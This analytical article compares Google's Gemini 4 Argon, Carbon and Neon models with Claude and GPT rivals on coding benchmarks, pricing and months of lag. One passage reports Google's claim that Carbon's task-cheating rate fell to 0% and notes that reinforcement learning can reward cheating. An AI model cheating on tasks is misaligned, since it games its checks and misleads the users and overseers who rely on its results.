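When a developer picks Gemini 3.8 Flash in another company's editor, Google gets paid for the tokens but doesn't gain an Antigravity user. The other company keeps the customer and the record of the session. Antigravity can also run Claude models, so some of its 5 million weekly users may use it for Claude.

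## Did Gemini 4 close the gap?

Gemini 4 very nearly closed the gap in measured coding ability. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon, the newest of Google's larger models, 59 on an index of coding agents, compared with 58 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison, dated 18 November, has no score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. Google was also late to reach this level, since Opus 5.5 had been out for at least seven weeks.

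### Argon, Carbon and Neon

After abandoning Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google moved to a new generation and announced three large models in seven weeks, along with a faster one called Hydrogen.

| Model | Announced | Who could use it | Price per million input/output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Selected users, then paying users from mid-October | $2/$10 to 30 November, then $4/$20 |
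| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Selected cybersecurity defenders, then Ultra subscribers and paying API customers from 10 November | $2/$10 to 30 November, then $4/$20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Pro and Ultra subscribers and paying API customers | $3/$15 |

Argon was much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash at difficult command-line work. Flash had completed 19% of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 57% for Argon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64%, Opus 5.5 60% and GPT-6 Astra 59%, so Argon completed about two fewer tasks than Opus. Google's claim that Argon had reached the frontier on some coding benchmarks was fair for this one.

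Four weeks later, Cognition released a harder version of its FrontierCode benchmark, which gave a different result. FrontierCode grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, not just whether the code runs. The reference solutions in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) modify 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
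|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Argon trailed Opus by 7 points on the old version of the test and by 19 on the new one. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ran the new test separately and got 25.7% for Argon. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna scored 25.2%, and a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%. By November, Luna cost a twentieth of Argon's discounted price per token. Gemini 3.7 Flash had also done badly when graders judged the quality of its code, so this may be a lasting weakness of Google's models.

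Carbon did better. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 on the Coding Agent Index in Antigravity, compared with 62 for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Carbon scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On FrontierCode 1.1, it scored 51% and Opus scored 56%. Each model ran in its maker's own harness, so these scores measure the products that customers buy.

Google's launch post attributes some of Carbon's improvement to "using more tokens than Argon". In *Two Hours of Carbon*, the developer paddo (2026) ran the model at medium effort on bugs from a company's codebase. Carbon produced 17 clean runs out of 20, the best result so far on that test, but took about 30 minutes per fix. With four sessions running in parallel, it used up the quota of a $99.99 subscription in two hours. By then, thirteen runs had finished, and four stopped halfway through a fix.

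Argon had completed 16 clean runs on the same test. The difference doesn't show that Carbon is better, because two models that each succeed 80% of the time would get different totals in about 84% of such comparisons.

Google also reported that Carbon's rate of cheating on tasks had fallen to 0%, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026). This is encouraging, since reinforcement learning can reward cheating. But a model that never cheats in 300 attempts could still have a true cheating rate of about 1%.

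In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the third model as frontier-level intelligence for complex coding at a lower cost. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, Google's evidence included Neon's rankings on outside indexes, including the Coding Agent Index. Neon's unrounded score on that index was about three points higher than Carbon's. Unlike Argon and Carbon, Neon was available to paying customers on the day Google announced it.

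### Were the engineers right about Carbon?

Google employees had judged Carbon before anyone outside the company could measure it. On 10 October, Business Insider reported that Google was testing the model in Jetski, the internal tool where engineers had reportedly tried Gemini 3.8 Flash. One employee told Business Insider that Carbon felt like Opus 5.5 for coding, but that a firmer judgment would need more testing. In an internal channel, one colleague also compared it with Opus 5.5 and another called it really good. *编程体验接近Opus 5.5？* (杨, 2026) gives a detailed account in Chinese of the Business Insider report.

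Employees were generally positive about early versions of Argon too. But one thought an early version still trailed the leading models on some coding tasks and felt more like the older Claude Opus 5.

These impressions are much easier to check than September's, because the employees named specific versions of Opus. Independent scores for Carbon came out 18 days later. Carbon scored three points below Opus 5.5 on the Coding Agent Index and five below it on FrontierCode 1.1, so "felt like Opus 5.5" was slightly generous but basically right.

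The comparison of Argon with Opus 5 is harder to assess. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Argon scored 57%, between Opus 5 at 52% and Opus 5.5 at 60%. The test has so few tasks that this result is only weak evidence against the employee's comparison. On FrontierCode 2.0, Argon scored far below Opus 5.5, which fits the employee's view that Argon trailed the frontier on some tasks.

The employee may also have tried a different model from the one Google released. Internal documents that Business Insider saw list several Gemini 4 versions, and Google chose one known internally as "Barium-B" to release under the name Argon. Carbon could also have changed between 10 October, when it was in Jetski, and its release.

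Outsiders immediately noticed how slow Carbon was, but none of the quoted comments mentions it. In October, testers found the model on Arena, a website where people vote between answers from unnamed models. 新智元's *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon首批实测曝光，手感直逼Opus 5.5* reports that two models on the site shared the name "gemini-4-argon", and that testers identified the slower one as Carbon. One tester found it two to four times slower than Argon, depending on the task. That might not bother engineers who leave an agent running while they do other work, but it would bother a customer waiting for a fix.

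The same testers praised Carbon's 3D scenes, including a complete Super Mario level, but found its web page designs ordinary. 新智元 plausibly suggests this is because a program can check whether objects in a 3D scene collide correctly, whereas a page's white space, font size and button placement are matters of taste.

So a few Google engineers using Jetski were roughly right about a new model's coding ability. This makes the September report only slightly more credible, because someone guessing at random whether a model was behind, level with or ahead of Opus would be right a third of the time, and a reporter hears only from the employees who choose to talk. The negative comment about Argon is probably the best evidence that the employees weren't simply promoting Google's models.

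### Carbon's first place

Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the general measure on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had ranked tenth, on the day Google announced it. A Gemini model had last ranked first in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The index had changed a good deal in between. On 4 September, two days after the release of 3.8 Flash, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests of office work and documents and removed a science test that had become too easy. At least one more revision followed before late October. On 27 October, the day before Carbon's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, in which five of the nine tests were new or upgraded.

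| Model | 2 September | 30 September | 27–28 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 41 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 59 |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable. Within the columns, Argon scored 12 points above 3.8 Flash, and Carbon scored nine above Argon. Flash's 59 in September and Carbon's 59 in October therefore don't mean that Google made no progress in eight weeks.

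The changes also affected the ranking. Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra in September but was seven points behind it on version 5, although neither model had a new release. This is partly because FrontierCode 2.0, on which Argon did so badly, makes up 15% of the new index. The September tie depended heavily on which tests the index included at the time.

Carbon led by only one point. It scored highest on four of the nine tests, those covering expert questions, scientific research on the command line, factual knowledge and office automation. Artificial Analysis pointed out that Carbon did not lead in coding.

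Carbon held first place for less than two weeks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had taken the lead by the time Google opened Carbon to the public the next day. Most customers therefore never had access to Carbon while it was the top model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place, and Neon ranked third when it came out on 18 November.

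### Who led the coding tests?

The Coding Agent Index changed as well. In late October, Artificial Analysis reported Carbon's results on FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* now uses FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a set of technical questions about code. By the November article, Carbon's score had fallen from 59 to 55 and Opus 5.5's from 62 to 58. Neon's 59 is therefore a better result than Carbon's original 59.

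| Date | Coding test | Best rival | Google's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | DeepSWE v1.1 | Claude Opus 5, 74.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.7% |
| 2 September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 19.1% |
| 30 September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64% | Argon, 57% |
| 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% | Argon, 26.3% |
| 27–28 October | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Carbon, 64% |
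| 28 October | Coding Agent Index, earlier tests | Claude Opus 5.5, 62 | Carbon, 59 |
| 18 November | Coding Agent Index, current tests | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, 58 | Neon, 59 |

Carbon stayed three points behind Opus 5.5 when the tests changed, which suggests a small but real difference. Neon's one-point lead over the Claude models is much weaker evidence, because the current index covers only 322 tasks across its three tests, too few for one point to establish a leader.

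It is also unclear where OpenAI stood. GPT-6 Astra was close behind Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode in October. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Neon on the general index in November and might well have beaten it at coding too.

Google ranked better overall in users' votes on Arena for 9–15 November than in the coding tests. Carbon had 1,526 points and Argon 1,522, a difference within the margin of error, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,511 and Opus 5.5 with 1,507. But Anthropic still led the separate rankings for agents and for front-end coding, according to 博阳. Models appear only after collecting enough votes, so one released that week could easily be missing. The votes measure which answers people like, and some voters had already learned to recognize Carbon by its speed.

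### How many months behind?

The gap is the difference between Google's score and a rival's on a given date, while the lag is how long Google takes to reach a score after the rival does. The gap can change even if Google's pace doesn't. If rivals gain eight points a month on a test, a company that is one month behind will trail by eight points. If the rivals then stop improving, the company will close the gap a month later without improving any faster.

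Fable 5.2, released in November, scored no higher on the Coding Agent Index than Opus 5.5, which was already out in September. Artificial Analysis tested Fable one step below its maximum effort, so Fable's best score may be higher. Neon would still have been behind if Anthropic's newest model had improved as much at coding as Google's did.

The lag can be estimated by looking for the earliest known date on which a rival had about the same score as Google's model.

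| Coding test | Google's score | Similar score by a rival | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 3.8 Flash, 73.7% on 2 September | GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.7% in July | 5–9 weeks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Argon, 57% on 30 September | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% on 1 September | about 4 weeks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carbon, 64% on 28 October | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64% by 30 September | 4–8 weeks |
| Coding Agent Index | Neon, 59 on 18 November | Claude Opus 5.5, 58, out by 30 September | 7–11 weeks |

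The upper limits in the last two rows assume that the Claude 5.5 models came out after 2 September, when Opus 5 was still the newest Opus. Overall, Google was probably one to three months behind by these measures.

This estimate is rough, mainly because it treats scores that differ by a point or two as equal. If those differences counted, the last row would show no lag, since neither Claude model had reached 59, but Neon's lead would then depend on a difference that is probably noise. Older rival models may also have been good enough to match Google's scores before anyone ran these tests on them, which would make the true lag longer. Carbon's and Sonnet's scores are also hard to compare, because Carbon's 64% comes from a run in the Antigravity harness and Sonnet's comes from a different set of tests.

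The table uses Google's announcement dates, but most customers got Argon and Carbon about two weeks later. Carbon's lag on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was six to ten weeks when measured to general release.

The lag also varies by type of work. At the end of October, Argon scored only about as high on FrontierCode 2.0 as much cheaper models. Without scores for older Claude and GPT models, there is no good way to estimate how many months behind Argon was on this benchmark, but it could easily be more than three. 3.8 Flash's September results were just as uneven.

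### Cost, and the place of Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google's larger models were cheaper than Anthropic's but generally not OpenAI's. On the Coding Agent Index, Neon ($6.86 per task) scored practically the same as Opus 5.5 ($12.61) and Fable 5.2 ($15.47) at about half the cost.

OpenAI's models were harder to undercut. On the general index in late October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27 per task. Carbon scored four points more but cost $7.76 at its standard price, about six times as much. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Artificial Analysis found that the company's models gave the highest score available at most levels of spending.

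With the price rise scheduled for 1 December, Carbon now costs more per token than Neon, even though Neon scores slightly higher. Carbon also took about 36 minutes per task on the general index, compared with about 21 for Neon. Google still recommends Carbon for the hardest long-running work, but a team with a few such jobs should probably try both.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is no longer Google's best coding model, three months after its release. Google now offers Neon for complex coding and Hydrogen for fast everyday work. In November, Google still sold 3.8 Flash at its introductory price, a quarter of Neon's price per token. From January, Flash will cost half as much as Neon.

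Flash also has much cheaper competitors than it did in September. Franzen lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, less than a seventh of Flash's introductory price. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs the same as Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and five times as much for longer ones, which raises the cost of running an agent that resends a long history. Even at the higher rate, Haiku costs less per token than Flash.
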